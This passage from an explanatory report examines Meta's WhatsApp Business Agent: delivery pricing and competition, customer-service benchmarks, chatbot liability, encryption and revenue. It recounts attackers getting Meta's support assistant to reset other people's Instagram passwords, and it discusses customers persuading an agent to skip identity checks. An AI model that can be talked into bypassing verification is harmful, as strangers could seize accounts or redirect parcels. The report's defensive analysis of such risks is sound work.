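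Ribera also said the European fee was too high for competitors to sustain, but gave no figures. The Brazilian charge makes this credible. In Meta's own example, an assistant answers one question in three messages, which would cost almost 19 cents in Brazil. A $20 monthly subscription, about the price of ChatGPT Plus, would cover delivery charges for only 320 messages, or fewer than 11 a day. Many people pay nothing for their assistant, so its maker would lose money on every reply to them.

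Meta was also charging AI assistants far more than it charged other businesses. In March, when the fee began, a shop in Brazil paid nothing to deliver a free-form reply. Since October it has paid 0.68 cents after its free allowance, about a ninth of the assistants' rate. Meta set that rate to match its price for marketing messages, although an assistant can only write to people who have written to it.

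Meta has publicly objected to the European order on grounds of fairness. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) quotes a Meta statement saying the Commission had decided that "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" could use a paid product for free. Meta's complaint is that European companies that paid for WhatsApp would be subsidising them.

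Meta's complaint was only partly fair in June. Meta did not yet charge any business for free-form replies, so the order gave assistants the same terms as everyone else. Businesses did pay for templates, but an assistant that only answers questions hardly needs them. The complaint has become stronger since 1 October. A French shop that uses an outside chatbot now pays for replies beyond its free allowance, while OpenAI can send any number of ChatGPT's replies to French users for free.

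### The charge on outside business bots

Businesses that use outside AI now pay Meta's delivery charge on top of the supplier's bill, while those that use Meta's agent pay one combined charge. Meta therefore sets the price of its own agent and part of the price of competing products.

The timing looks bad for Meta because it announced the end of free delivery for outside chatbots on 1 July 2026, the day it opened its own agent platform. If Meta raises its delivery rates, outside AI becomes more expensive, while Meta's own agent costs the same unless Meta also changes the token price.

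Meta says in its notice about the changes that the new prices reflect the value of the messages to businesses, but this doesn't explain why prices differ between countries. Meta charges 22 times as much to deliver an outside bot's reply in Kuwait as in Sri Lanka, while a reply from its own agent, including delivery, costs the same in both. In Kuwait, delivery alone costs about as much as a complete reply from Meta's agent, so even an outside supplier that gave its AI away would struggle to undercut Meta once the free messages had run out.

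Competition lawyers call this kind of problem a margin squeeze. It can arise when a dominant company sells its rivals something they need and also competes with them for customers. If the difference between what the company charges customers and what it charges rivals is too small to cover an equally efficient rival's costs, that rival cannot make a profit. At Meta's prices, the difference is close to zero in Kuwait but between 3.3 and 4.3 cents a reply in Brazil, which is enough to cover a simple AI at Meta's own estimate of 2 cents.

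Small shops also have a practical reason to choose Meta's agent. They can switch it on in the phone app, but they would have to connect to the WhatsApp Business Platform before using an outside chatbot.

Several features of the pricing count against the claim that Meta favours its own agent. The delivery charge also applies to replies that employees type, so Meta did not design it only for rival AI. The monthly free messages would cover all the replies of many small businesses, whereas Meta's agent has no free allowance on the agent platform. Simple outside bots are still cheaper than Meta's agent in countries with low delivery rates, such as Brazil.

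Businesses that advertise may do better with an outside bot, because Meta delivers the bot's replies for free for a period after a customer clicks an ad, but charges the full token price for replies from its own agent. This suggests that Meta is not trying to push every business towards its agent.

Meta also turns away customers that its rivals can serve, such as banks and clinics. These businesses can still use outside AI on WhatsApp, and Meta earns only the delivery charge from them.

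The charge gives Meta an advantage mainly where delivery is expensive and a business sends many more than 1,000 replies a month. A large shop in Kuwait has a strong financial reason to choose Meta's agent, while a small shop in Brazil has almost none. Meta treated general-purpose assistants much more harshly. It first excluded them entirely, then charged them a fee that three authorities either refused to accept or ruled out in advance.

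The four authorities' orders do not cover the October charges. They were issued earlier and protect only general-purpose assistants, so an outside supplier of business chatbots could not rely on them to get free delivery. The supplier would need to make a new complaint, and would probably have to show that Meta's prices leave an efficient competitor too little profit to stay in business. Kuwait would be a better place to look for that evidence than Brazil, which Meta chose for its own price comparison.

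## What can go wrong when the agent speaks and acts for a business?

Meta Business Agent can misinform a customer or take a wrong action, and the business will usually have to fix the mistake. The agent also changes who can read the chats. Once a small shop turns it on, WhatsApp no longer considers the shop's chats end-to-end encrypted.

### Wrong answers and wrong actions

If the agent gives a florist's customer the wrong closing time, the customer makes a wasted trip and probably complains. A wrong action can be harder to notice. For example, a customer with two orders might ask to cancel one, and the agent might cancel the other and confirm that it is done. The chat would look fine, and nobody would find out until the bouquet the customer had tried to cancel arrived.

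Customer service agents typically fail by giving incorrect information, breaking the company's rules, leaving transactions unfinished or misunderstanding what the customer wants, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). A manager who reads only the agent's replies could miss many of these failures, so researchers check what the agent did to the company's records.

### How researchers test customer-service agents

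The best-known test, tau-bench, came out in 2024. A language model plays a customer with a goal, such as switching to an earlier flight. The agent talks to this customer, follows the company's rules and uses software tools to look up or change records. The test compares the final records with the correct outcome.

The shop version has 115 tasks, including cancellations, returns and address changes, according to *CAST* (2026). The agent has 15 tools, seven of which can change data in an invented shop with 1,000 orders. Other versions cover an airline and a mobile phone company. The latest edition adds banking and spoken conversations, according to *SEATauBench* (2026).

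In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) adapted the airline, shop and phone company tests to Japanese, with Japanese names, addresses and prices. They ran each task three times on 18 models. The table shows how often four of those models succeeded.

| Model | Airline | Shop | Phone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 90.7% | 84.5% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 84.7% | 83.0% | 90.9% |
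| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 84.0% | 78.9% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (a small model from Alibaba) | 24.0% | 6.7% | 33.6% |

The best models fail less often than these scores suggest, because the simulated customer also makes mistakes. Yano and colleagues had another model find the cause of each failure. For the 63 shop failures of GLM-5.2, a strong Chinese model, the reviewing model attributed 36 to the simulated customer, 23 to the agent and four to the test itself.

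About 10 percent of the airline and shop tasks in the original tau-bench had no fair solution. In some, the simulated customer's instructions did not specify which of several payment cards to use, so the agent had to guess.

The original test also left out attempts in which a model repeatedly returned an empty reply. Qwen3.5-4B did this in half of its airline attempts and still scored 93.3 percent. When Yano and colleagues counted those attempts as failures, its score in English fell to 28.7 percent. A customer who gets no reply would count that as a failure, so older scores for small models are a poor guide for a business choosing a cheap chatbot.

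Most models also did worse in Japanese than in English on tasks that needed no repair. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.1 percent in English and 85.4 percent in Japanese on the airline tasks, though it did better in Japanese on the phone company tasks. Meta advertises that its agent can reply in the customer's language, but an agent that passes a business's tests in English may do worse in another language.

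### Why repetition matters

An agent that handles 95 percent of conversations correctly sounds good. But a florist with 20 enquiries a day would get through a whole day without a failure only about 36 percent of the time:

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

The calculation assumes that one failure does not make another more likely.

| Success rate per conversation | Chance that 20 in a row succeed | Expected failures in 1,000 conversations |
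|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 100 |
| 95% | 36% | 50 |
| 99% | 82% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 1 |

In practice, failures can come in groups. If the florist enters a wrong price, the agent may repeat it to everyone who asks.

Researchers also want to know whether an agent can repeat its success on the same task. They use a measure called pass^k, the chance that k attempts at one task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate is:

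pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The researchers then average the result over all tasks.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested AI models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks in areas such as retail, travel bookings and car insurance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, at 66.5 percent of attempts, but completed only 47.5 percent of the tasks all 20 times. Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, succeeded in 57.4 percent of attempts but completed only 17.6 percent of the tasks all 20 times.

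Claude Opus 5's failures must have been concentrated in certain tasks, because if it had been equally likely to fail at every task, it would have completed almost none of them 20 times in a row. A business can therefore look for the requests that often fail and send them to staff. This would be harder with Kimi-K3, whose failures were spread over more tasks.

Li and colleagues also found that, on average, about 80 percent of failed attempts involved trouble with tools. For example, an agent could not recover from a failed lookup, or carried on as if a rejected request had gone through. In another 10 percent, the agent changed the records incorrectly.

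These tasks were harder than many of the tasks a small business needs done. The booking tasks took almost nine actions on average and required the agent to follow a policy of about 3,700 words, while the garage appointment described earlier took only two tool calls. But Li and colleagues simulated cooperative customers whose goals did not change, and real customers can be confused, impatient or dishonest.

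### Has anyone tested Meta's agent?

Neither Yano and colleagues nor Li and colleagues list a Meta model in their main results, so their scores do not measure Meta Business Agent. Even a score for Muse Spark, one of the models behind the agent, would not include the effects of Meta's instructions, the business's information and the handoff system. No independent group appears to have published an accuracy score for the agent itself.

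The most detailed outside evidence is a list of faults from 360dialog, which in November still described the agent as in early access. Besides the trouble with files and lost context, 360dialog found that the agent does not always reply in the customer's language. Meta also suspends the agent if a business uses up its credit line, so a busy month could leave customers without the agent. The list is useful for planning, but it does not show how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

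A business can measure this itself, but 20 test conversations are too few. An agent that succeeds only 86 percent of the time would still get all 20 right about one time in 20. To rule out a success rate below 99 percent with the same confidence, the business would need about 300 test conversations in a row without a failure. The test conversations should also resemble what customers really ask.

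### Who answers for a false promise?

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt had asked about fares for bereaved travellers after his grandmother died in 2022. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after the trip, and the airline refused to pay.

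Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected this because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on that site.

The chatbot's reply linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was more accurate than another. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. He received about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

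The decision came from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and it does not bind other courts. But its reasoning fits a business agent well. A florist chooses to switch the agent on, and customers see the florist's name at the top of the chat. If the agent promises free delivery, the florist would have trouble arguing that the promise was Meta's.

The case for holding a business to its agent's promise is weaker if the customer could not reasonably have believed the promise. Someone who tricks the agent into offering all the roses for a wedding for one euro did not rely on that offer the way Moffatt relied on the airline.

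In a notice to customers, Meta warns that AI answers may be inaccurate and calls the AI's guidance "suggestions" that don't guarantee a particular outcome. A business should not count on this notice for protection, because the customer may never have opened it. Air Canada was held liable for its chatbot's wrong answer even though the chatbot had linked to the correct policy.

If a business tries to recover its loss from Meta, Meta's general terms for the WhatsApp Business Platform make it harder to argue that Meta has to honour the agent's promises. The terms state that Meta and the business are independent contractors and that neither has authority to bind the other. This clause governs the relationship between the two companies, so it would not stop a customer's claim against the business.

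A business suing Meta under these terms would have to do so in California. The terms date from October 2025 and do not mention answers written by AI. Before letting the agent handle expensive orders, the business should also check the Business AI terms it accepted during setup for limits on Meta's liability.

A business that uses an outside chatbot still has the problem. WhatsApp's terms make a business "solely and fully liable" for what its outside service providers do, according to PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly*. The business may get better terms from a smaller supplier, but only if it negotiates them.

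WhatsApp also requires businesses that automate replies in the customer service window to offer a "prompt, clear, and direct" route to further help, such as a transfer to a person, a phone number or an email address. A transfer to an inbox that nobody watches probably wouldn't meet that standard, so a shop without evening staff would do better to have the agent give customers an email address in the evening.

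### The attack on Instagram accounts

Days before the London event, news broke that attackers had taken over Instagram accounts through another Meta AI product, its support assistant. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that Meta had announced the assistant in March to help people with account problems. Attackers got it to help them reset the passwords to other people's accounts.

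Hackers took over the Obama White House's dormant account and that of a senior member of the US Space Force, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. On Monday 1 June, a Meta spokesperson said the company had fixed the problem. The next day, more users reported losing their accounts, and people in the groups that had shared the method claimed it still worked.

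At the London event on Wednesday, Gleit, Meta's head of product, answered questions about the attack. "It wasn't the agent," she told Reuters. Meta was still investigating, but she said that the fault was in a technical check in a separate system and that people had discovered it because they were using the agent.

Meta later confirmed that its systems had failed to verify email addresses during password resets, according to Muncaster's *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (2026), which supports her on where the fault was. The bug exposed 20,225 accounts. Tech Times' *Meta AI Support Breach* (2026) describes them as "potentially compromised", although its headline states that attackers hijacked all of them.

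Reports differ on how long the problem lasted. Tech Times gives six weeks, while *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) describes months of abuse. Tangermann also mentions several months, citing messages between the hackers, but the assistant was less than three months old if it launched in March.

Two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, seems to have protected accounts. Tangermann initially reported that the attackers could get past it, but Whittaker wrote after Meta's disclosure that the bug affected accounts without it. Krebs on Security's *Hackers Used Meta’s AI Support Bot to Seize Instagram Accounts* (2026) also reports that the hackers had said their method failed against protected accounts.

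### What the attack means for an agent with connectors

The support assistant is a different product from Meta Business Agent, and none of these reports describes a similar attack on a business's agent. Meta found that the security check itself had failed, so the case does not show that a language model bypassed a working one.

Still, Gleit's answer is only partly reassuring. Meta had given its assistant access to a sensitive function without making sure that the check behind it worked. The assistant made the weakness easy to find and exploit, because anyone could ask it for help at any hour.

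Attackers have long persuaded human employees to reset passwords. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* therefore gives employees too much credit when it argues that one would have verified the identity of the person asking. But an employee may at least become suspicious when the same strange request arrives many times in one morning.

Connectors create a similar risk for a business. Suppose a shop's order system has a function for changing delivery addresses. Until now only employees have used it, and they confirmed callers' identities first, so the software has no check of its own. If the shop connects that function to the agent, a stranger with an order number might be able to redirect someone else's parcel.

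The shop could instruct the agent to verify the customer first, but the model might not always follow the instruction, and a dishonest customer could try to persuade it to skip the check. Putting the check in the order system is safer because neither what the customer writes nor what the model concludes can affect it. The system can refuse the change unless the order belongs to the WhatsApp number that Meta supplies automatically.

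Even this does not prove who is holding the phone. For large refunds or changes to an account's contact details, the shop could require an employee's approval or send a code to the email address already on file. The shop could also let the agent look up orders but not change them. This would be somewhat less convenient, but the agent could no longer make the worst mistakes.

Most of this does not apply to a florist using the ready-made agent, because that agent has no documented way to connect to an order system. The florist's main risk is still that the agent will give a wrong answer.

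### Who can read the chat?

End-to-end encryption means that only the sender and the recipient have the keys to read a message, so the company that carries it cannot. WhatsApp encrypts every message on its way to a business, but the business decides where the message goes, and it can choose Meta.

WhatsApp's *About end-to-end encryption* explains which business chats the company considers end-to-end encrypted.

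| How the business handles its chats | Who has access | End-to-end encrypted, according to WhatsApp? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff answer in the WhatsApp Business app | The customer, the business and any suppliers it chooses | Yes |
| The business uses the Platform and stores messages itself | The customer, the business and any suppliers it chooses | Yes |
| Meta stores the messages for the business | The customer and the business, with Meta as host | No |
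| Meta's AI helps to answer | The customer, the business, Meta and possibly Meta's service providers | No |

The agent therefore affects encryption most for small shops. A florist who answers customers by hand in the phone app has end-to-end encrypted chats, but they lose that status when the florist switches on the agent. The change is smaller for larger businesses because the agent platform requires the version of the WhatsApp Business Platform that Meta hosts, and WhatsApp does not consider chats that Meta stores to be end-to-end encrypted, with or without the agent.

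WhatsApp can still describe a chat with an outside chatbot as "end-to-end encrypted" when the business passes the messages to an AI company, which WhatsApp treats as one of the business's suppliers. Customers can learn from this description whether Meta receives their messages as part of an optional service, but not how many other companies can read them.

The ready-made agent also learns from past chats unless the owner withholds them. Customers may have written those messages when only the florist could read them, and Meta presumably has to process them for the agent to learn. An owner whose customers have shared private details, such as a message for a funeral wreath, has a good reason to withhold the chats.

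In May 2026, Texas sued Meta, alleging that WhatsApp does not provide the end-to-end encryption it has long claimed, according to Ars Technica's *Texas AG sues Meta over claims that WhatsApp doesn't provide end-to-end encryption* (2026). Zuckerberg told the US Senate in 2018 that the company saw none of the content in WhatsApp. Whatever the court decides about personal messages, his statement does not fit chats with the agent, because WhatsApp says that Meta receives them.

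### Do the chats train AI or inform advertising?

WhatsApp says that Meta uses the chats to write replies and to improve the quality of its AI. Meta also tells customers that their messages may help improve "AI at Meta", which covers more than the one business's agent. Neither company says whether this includes training new models, but it is safer for customers to assume that it can.

It is less clear whether Meta will use customers' chats with the agent to choose the ads they see. WhatsApp promises that Meta will not "automatically" use messages to a business in this way, but it makes this promise when describing Meta's service for storing messages and responding to customers. It does not repeat the promise in the separate item about AI, so the promise may not cover chats with the agent.

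In either case, WhatsApp allows the business to use chats for its own marketing, including ads on Meta's apps. Someone who asks the florist about wedding flowers could later see the florist's wedding ads on Instagram, even if Meta itself never uses the chat for advertising.

Customers can save a copy of these chats with the command /download-ai-info and delete the current conversation with /reset-ai, according to Meta's notice, last updated in July 2025. Deleting a conversation removes it for the customer, Meta and the business. A customer who wants to hold the business to a promise should therefore save the chat before deleting it, and the business should keep its own record of orders and agreed refunds.

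A business that uses the agent is still responsible for its legal duties to its customers. WhatsApp requires businesses to publish a privacy policy and get any permissions they need to collect and share people's information. A florist who switches on the agent may need to update a privacy policy written when only employees read the messages.

### Do customers know that they are talking to an AI?

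Meta says it labels the AI's replies "generated by AI". WhatsApp also displays "uses AI from Meta" under the business's name. Meta and WhatsApp described these labels before the June launch, and Meta may have changed the wording since.

The label under the business's name shows customers from the start that the business uses AI, but it doesn't show who wrote a particular message. If an employee takes over halfway through, only the label on each reply shows where the AI stopped.

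Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI. People must be told this clearly, no later than their first interaction.

The requirement has an exception for cases where the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Meta would be unwise to rely on it, because the agent copies the business's tone and replies under the business's name. A visible line at the top of the chat probably meets the requirement, but a notice customers must open a menu to find probably does not.

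The duty falls on the provider, which for this agent is most likely Meta rather than the florist. A company that builds its own chatbot and runs it under its own name would have to meet the duty itself. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or, for most companies, 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

Article 50 also requires providers of AI that generates text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can detect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to meet this requirement. It did not propose delaying the duty to tell customers that they are talking to an AI.

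## How widely is the agent used, and what does it earn Meta?

More than a million businesses use the agent each week, but Meta's published accounts don't list its revenue separately. That revenue is probably still tiny by Meta's standards. If Meta charged the current token price for every conversation, a year at April's volume would bring in as much revenue as three to nine hours of advertising.

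### A million businesses, counted two ways

In June, Meta wrote that more than one million businesses were "already using" the agent. On its second-quarter results call on 29 July, it reported that more than one million businesses were using it each week. The weekly count is stricter, because the June post gave no time period and its total could include businesses that had tried the agent and then stopped using it.

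Use may therefore have grown between June and July even though the headline number didn't change. Nobody outside Meta can work out by how much, because "more than one million" is only a minimum both times.

The choice of measure can greatly change how widely used a product appears, as with Meta's Muse personal agents. Zuckerberg told investors in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up within six weeks of launch, and that about 25 percent used them on any given day, according to *Meta's CFO Susan Li has a new AI customer in mind* (Estrada, 2026). The number of people who had set one up was therefore about four times the number of daily users. Estrada's account of the call includes no new count for the business agent.

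The average business seems to use the agent lightly. Dividing April's 10 million weekly conversations by June's one million businesses gives about ten conversations a week for each. This estimate is rough because both numbers are rounded and come from different months, but it is far below the 140 a week that a florist with 20 enquiries a day would have. One million is about half a percent of the more than 200 million businesses that were using Meta's apps in 2024.

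*Meta wants to turn a billion customer chats into enterprise AI agents* (2026), an article from the trade site CIO.com, cites a Meta spokesperson as saying that the million businesses use Meta's agents in more than one billion threads, which would be about 1,000 threads per business. The billion is almost certainly Meta's count of all daily threads with business accounts, whether or not AI took part, so it would greatly overstate the agent's use.

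### Where the money appears in Meta's accounts

Meta reports income from paid messaging and subscriptions under "other revenue" for its apps, separately from advertising. In the first quarter of 2026, this was $885 million of Meta's $56.3 billion total revenue, according to MediaPost. Meta (2026) reported in July that it passed $1 billion in the second quarter.

In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's apps brought in about $1.1 billion from sources other than advertising. This is the difference between their total revenue of $64.158 billion, according to 杨 (2026), in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*, and their advertising revenue of $63.06 billion, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

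| Quarter | Total revenue | Advertising | Other revenue from the apps | Other revenue as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $51.24 billion | $50.08 billion | $0.69 billion | 1.3% |
| January to March 2026 | $56.31 billion | $55.02 billion | $0.89 billion | 1.6% |
| April to June 2026 | $60.80 billion | $59.36 billion | $1.01 billion | 1.7% |
| July to September 2026 | $64.60 billion | $63.06 billion | About $1.10 billion | 1.7% |

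The 2025 figures come from PPC Land, which attributes other revenue mainly to WhatsApp paid messaging and Meta Verified subscriptions. Paid messaging was probably the larger source. By late 2025 it was bringing in more than $2 billion a year, or about $500 million a quarter, and Meta had not yet started charging for the agent.

The third quarter was the first in which Meta could earn much directly from the agent, because it included two months of token charges and about two weeks of the new Meta One plans. Other revenue rose by about $90 million from the previous quarter, but it had risen by more than $120 million in the second quarter, when Meta was not yet charging for tokens.

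Year-over-year growth also slowed, from 73 percent in the second quarter to about 59 percent in the third. Changes in ordinary messaging could easily hide two months of early sales, so the slowdown doesn't show that the agent failed to sell. But revenue from the agent can't have jumped suddenly unless something else in the category fell sharply at the same time.

Consumer subscriptions make the rise harder to interpret. Meta One had reached 15 million subscriptions and trials by mid-September. If just a third of these were paid plans at $3.99 a month, such as Instagram Plus, Meta would receive about $20 million a month from people who may never have used a business agent.

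Fourth-quarter results won't show the agent's revenue any more clearly. Other revenue will presumably include the service-message charge that began in October, which also applies to replies that employees type, so a large increase could come mostly from businesses that don't use Meta's agent.

### An estimate of what the agent could earn

The calculation below is an estimate, not a figure from Meta. It starts with the 10 million weekly conversations that Meta reported in April and assumes that Meta bills all of them by the token:

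annual revenue = weekly conversations × 52 × replies per conversation × price per reply

The low case has four replies per conversation at 4 cents each, and the high case has ten at 5 cents. These match the short and long chats in Meta's pricing examples.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a year | 520 million | 520 million |
| Replies per conversation | 4 | 10 |
| Price per reply | 4 cents | 5 cents |
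| Revenue per conversation | 16 cents | 50 cents |
| **Revenue a year** | **$83 million** | **$260 million** |

Advertising brought in about $685 million a day in the third quarter. If advertising continued at that rate for a year, the agent's revenue would be between 0.03 and 0.1 percent of advertising revenue.

The estimate could be too low or too high. The number of conversations grew tenfold in the first months of 2026, and Meta has since opened the agent to many more businesses, so 10 million a week is probably too low by now. But the small businesses using the ready-made agent, which made up most or all of April's users, don't pay by the token, and many probably stay within the free allowance and pay nothing.

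Subscriptions would not change the scale much. If one million businesses each paid $14.99 a month for Essential, the cheapest business plan, Meta would receive about $180 million a year. If one in ten of those businesses subscribed, it would receive about $18 million. Some would choose more expensive plans, but those in India would pay less than half the US price.

To bring in one percent as much as advertising, or about $2.5 billion a year, the agent would need roughly 100 million to 300 million token-billed conversations a week, which is 10 to 30 times April's total. That works out to about 14 million to 43 million a day. Meta already carries more than a billion daily threads with businesses, so it would have to persuade businesses to let the agent answer a few percent of them and to pay for it.

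Meta's profit from the agent will also be lower than its revenue, because the token price has to pay for computing as well as delivery. But the agent may also earn Meta money that isn't counted under other revenue. If a shop sells more because the agent answers everyone who clicks on its ads, the shop may buy more ads. Meta would record that money as advertising revenue, so outsiders would have trouble tracing it to the agent.

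### Spending on a much larger scale

Meta is spending far more on AI than the agent could soon repay. Its capital spending was $34.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier. Meta spent about $380 million a day that quarter, more than the high estimate of the agent's annual revenue. In October, it raised the lower end of its 2026 spending forecast, making the range $135 billion to $145 billion.

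This money pays for much more than business agents, including the computing behind Meta's advertising and consumer AI, so it would be unfair to expect the agent to cover it. But the spending explains why Meta wants new sources of income. Free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $2.1 billion a year later. Long-term debt rose from $58.7 billion to $83.7 billion in the first half of 2026.

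Investors have so far tolerated Meta's spending. Its shares rose more than 5 percent in after-hours trading on 21 October, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Advertising had done better than expected. Before the results, Melissa Otto, head of research at S&P Global's Visible Alpha, wrote that investors still wanted to know how the spending would produce returns for shareholders.

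Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, hoped AI for companies would become a new source of recurring revenue, but expected the opportunity to "develop over multiple years". She said Meta would increase its investment as customers showed that they wanted the products. Her remarks do not commit Meta to a revenue target or a date.

### The two enterprise units

The agent is part of Meta's broader attempt to sell AI to large companies. Enterprise Solutions, the team that Naomi Gleit described in London, supplies staff to install it. PYMNTS's *Meta Is Coming for Enterprise AI*, citing a report by The Information on an internal memo from Gleit, describes three roles on the team. Product managers lead the work with a customer, data engineers prepare the customer's data for Meta's AI, and software engineers connect Meta's products to the customer's existing systems.

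The industry calls such staff forward-deployed engineers. The data analysis company Palantir built its business this way over two decades, and AI companies have recently copied it. OpenAI started a subsidiary for this with more than $4 billion in initial investment, Anthropic formed a venture with Wall Street firms, Salesforce has promised 1,000 such engineers, and Google is building a team.

A large retailer might want this help because using Meta's agent platform means defining each connector, writing the agent's instructions and testing them, and the retailer's order system may be decades old. But engineers are expensive, and a team that writes custom code for every client costs more to expand than an app that a florist can switch on alone. In the memo, Gleit promises "repeatable playbooks and tooling" so that work for one customer can be reused for the next. Meta has not yet published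 results from any such project.

Meta Enterprise Platform, which Meta started on 28 September, is separate from the agent platform and has a wider purpose. Its head, CJ Desai, previously ran the database company MongoDB. Estrada describes a plan to combine Meta's models with products for businesses, programming interfaces and the agents in its messaging apps, and eventually to compete in parts of the enterprise software market. Meta could then charge for subscriptions, messages and use of its models.

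Li listed software development, productivity, sales, marketing and customer service as possible uses for agents. Meta Business Agent covers customer service and parts of sales and marketing. For the other uses, Meta would have to persuade companies to use its AI for work that doesn't happen on WhatsApp.

"We really don't believe that traditional enterprise companies have this locked down," Li said on the October call. She pointed out that some of the leading companies did not exist a few years ago and had succeeded by investing heavily in models, as Meta has done. Those examples are good evidence that a newcomer can win customers, but weaker evidence that Meta will, since several of its competitors have also invested in models and already have large companies as clients.

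### How the agent compares with Salesforce and Intercom

Salesforce's agent, Agentforce, works with the sales and service records that companies keep in Salesforce. Intercom, a customer-service software company, sells an agent called Fin. Both can answer customers on WhatsApp and other channels. The table shows list prices from the years given, so a buyer would need a current quote.

| | Meta Business Agent | Salesforce Agentforce | Intercom Fin |
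|---|---|---|---|
| Where it answers | WhatsApp, plus Messenger and Instagram for the ready-made version | Websites, WhatsApp and other channels | Web chat, email, WhatsApp and other channels |
| What the business pays for | Tokens, or a subscription for small businesses | Conversations or actions | Customer questions resolved |
| List price | $2 per million tokens, or about 4–5 cents a reply (2026) | $2 a conversation (2024) or 10 cents an action (2025) | 99 cents a resolution (2025) |
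| Connection to company records | Through connectors that the business defines | Built around Salesforce's own customer records | Through Intercom's or another company's support software |

Meta looks much cheaper than Fin or Agentforce for a simple chat. In Meta's example, a chat with a customer asking about opening hours costs about 16 cents, compared with 99 cents for Fin and $2 per conversation for Agentforce. A business using either rival on WhatsApp may also have to pay Meta to deliver the messages.

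The units divide the risk differently, however. A business pays for every reply from Meta's agent, including those in a long chat that ends with an angry customer asking for a person. Intercom charges only when Fin resolves the question, so it has a direct interest in Fin succeeding. The cost of a successful chat with Meta's agent is:

cost per resolution = cost per conversation / share of conversations resolved

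At 50 cents a conversation, Meta's agent would cost the same per resolved chat as Intercom's Fin if it resolved about half of its chats. At 16 cents, it would need to resolve only about one in six. This comparison leaves out the wages of the staff who finish the failed chats, which could easily exceed the price of the AI. It also depends on what counts as resolved, since Intercom has counted chats where the customer left without asking for more help.

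The choice may depend more on how a company's customers contact it. A retailer whose customers mostly send emails can't replace Fin or Agentforce with Meta's agent, while a shop that takes nearly all its orders on WhatsApp and has no Salesforce account gains little from paying for their extra channels.

### Why analysts think Meta could succeed

The technology analyst Carmi Levy told CIO.com that Meta's advantage is with small and medium-sized businesses. Many have spent years building a following on its apps, he said, so an agent inside tools they already know is easier to sell. Meta also doesn't need to bring their customers to a new service. Its apps averaged 3.64 billion daily users in September, according to Xinhua.

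Meta's second argument is that it has businesses' conversations with their customers. The spokesperson said the agent could use the context from these to send personalised marketing messages, follow up on orders and build loyalty, and that no other platform had the same combination of reach and context. This is convincing for a small shop, because the ready-made agent can learn from the shop's past chats. It is less convincing for the large companies the spokesperson was promoting the agent to, because the platform's documented sources of knowledge don't include past chats, and a large company may keep more useful customer records in Salesforce than in WhatsApp.

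Levy also thinks Meta has little choice but to pursue AI agents, because its social networks are maturing and it needs growth and profits to pay for its AI spending. That explains why Meta is trying to sell agents, but not why a business would buy one.

### Why they doubt it

Levy called it somewhat "off-brand" for Meta to seek business from large companies, and CIO.com described a crowded market in which Salesforce, Google, Microsoft and ServiceNow were already strong. Suppliers like these have spent years earning the trust of clients with complicated needs. Meta also narrows its own market by excluding finance, health and government from the agent platform.

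PYMNTS argues that Meta's main weakness in this market is institutional rather than technical, and cites Workplace, the version of Facebook for companies that Meta launched in 2016 to compete with Slack and Microsoft Teams. Workplace raised worries about data security and connected poorly with companies' other software. PYMNTS dates its closure to 2026, while Hwang, a reporter for DigitalToday, wrote that the service had ended two years earlier. The dates probably differ because Meta announced the closure in May 2024 and shut the product down in stages.

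The comparison with Workplace is limited because companies had to persuade their employees to use Workplace instead of tools they already had, whereas the agent works in apps that customers chose themselves. But the closure still matters to a company deciding whether to build on the agent platform. Connectors and instructions take time to write, so a buyer has reason to ask how long Meta will support them if revenue stays small.

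Security concerns have also returned. Levy said the theft of Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant would not help Meta gain the trust of large companies. Meta said the fault lay outside the assistant, but that may not reassure a company's security staff, who would be relying on Meta to get its security checks right.
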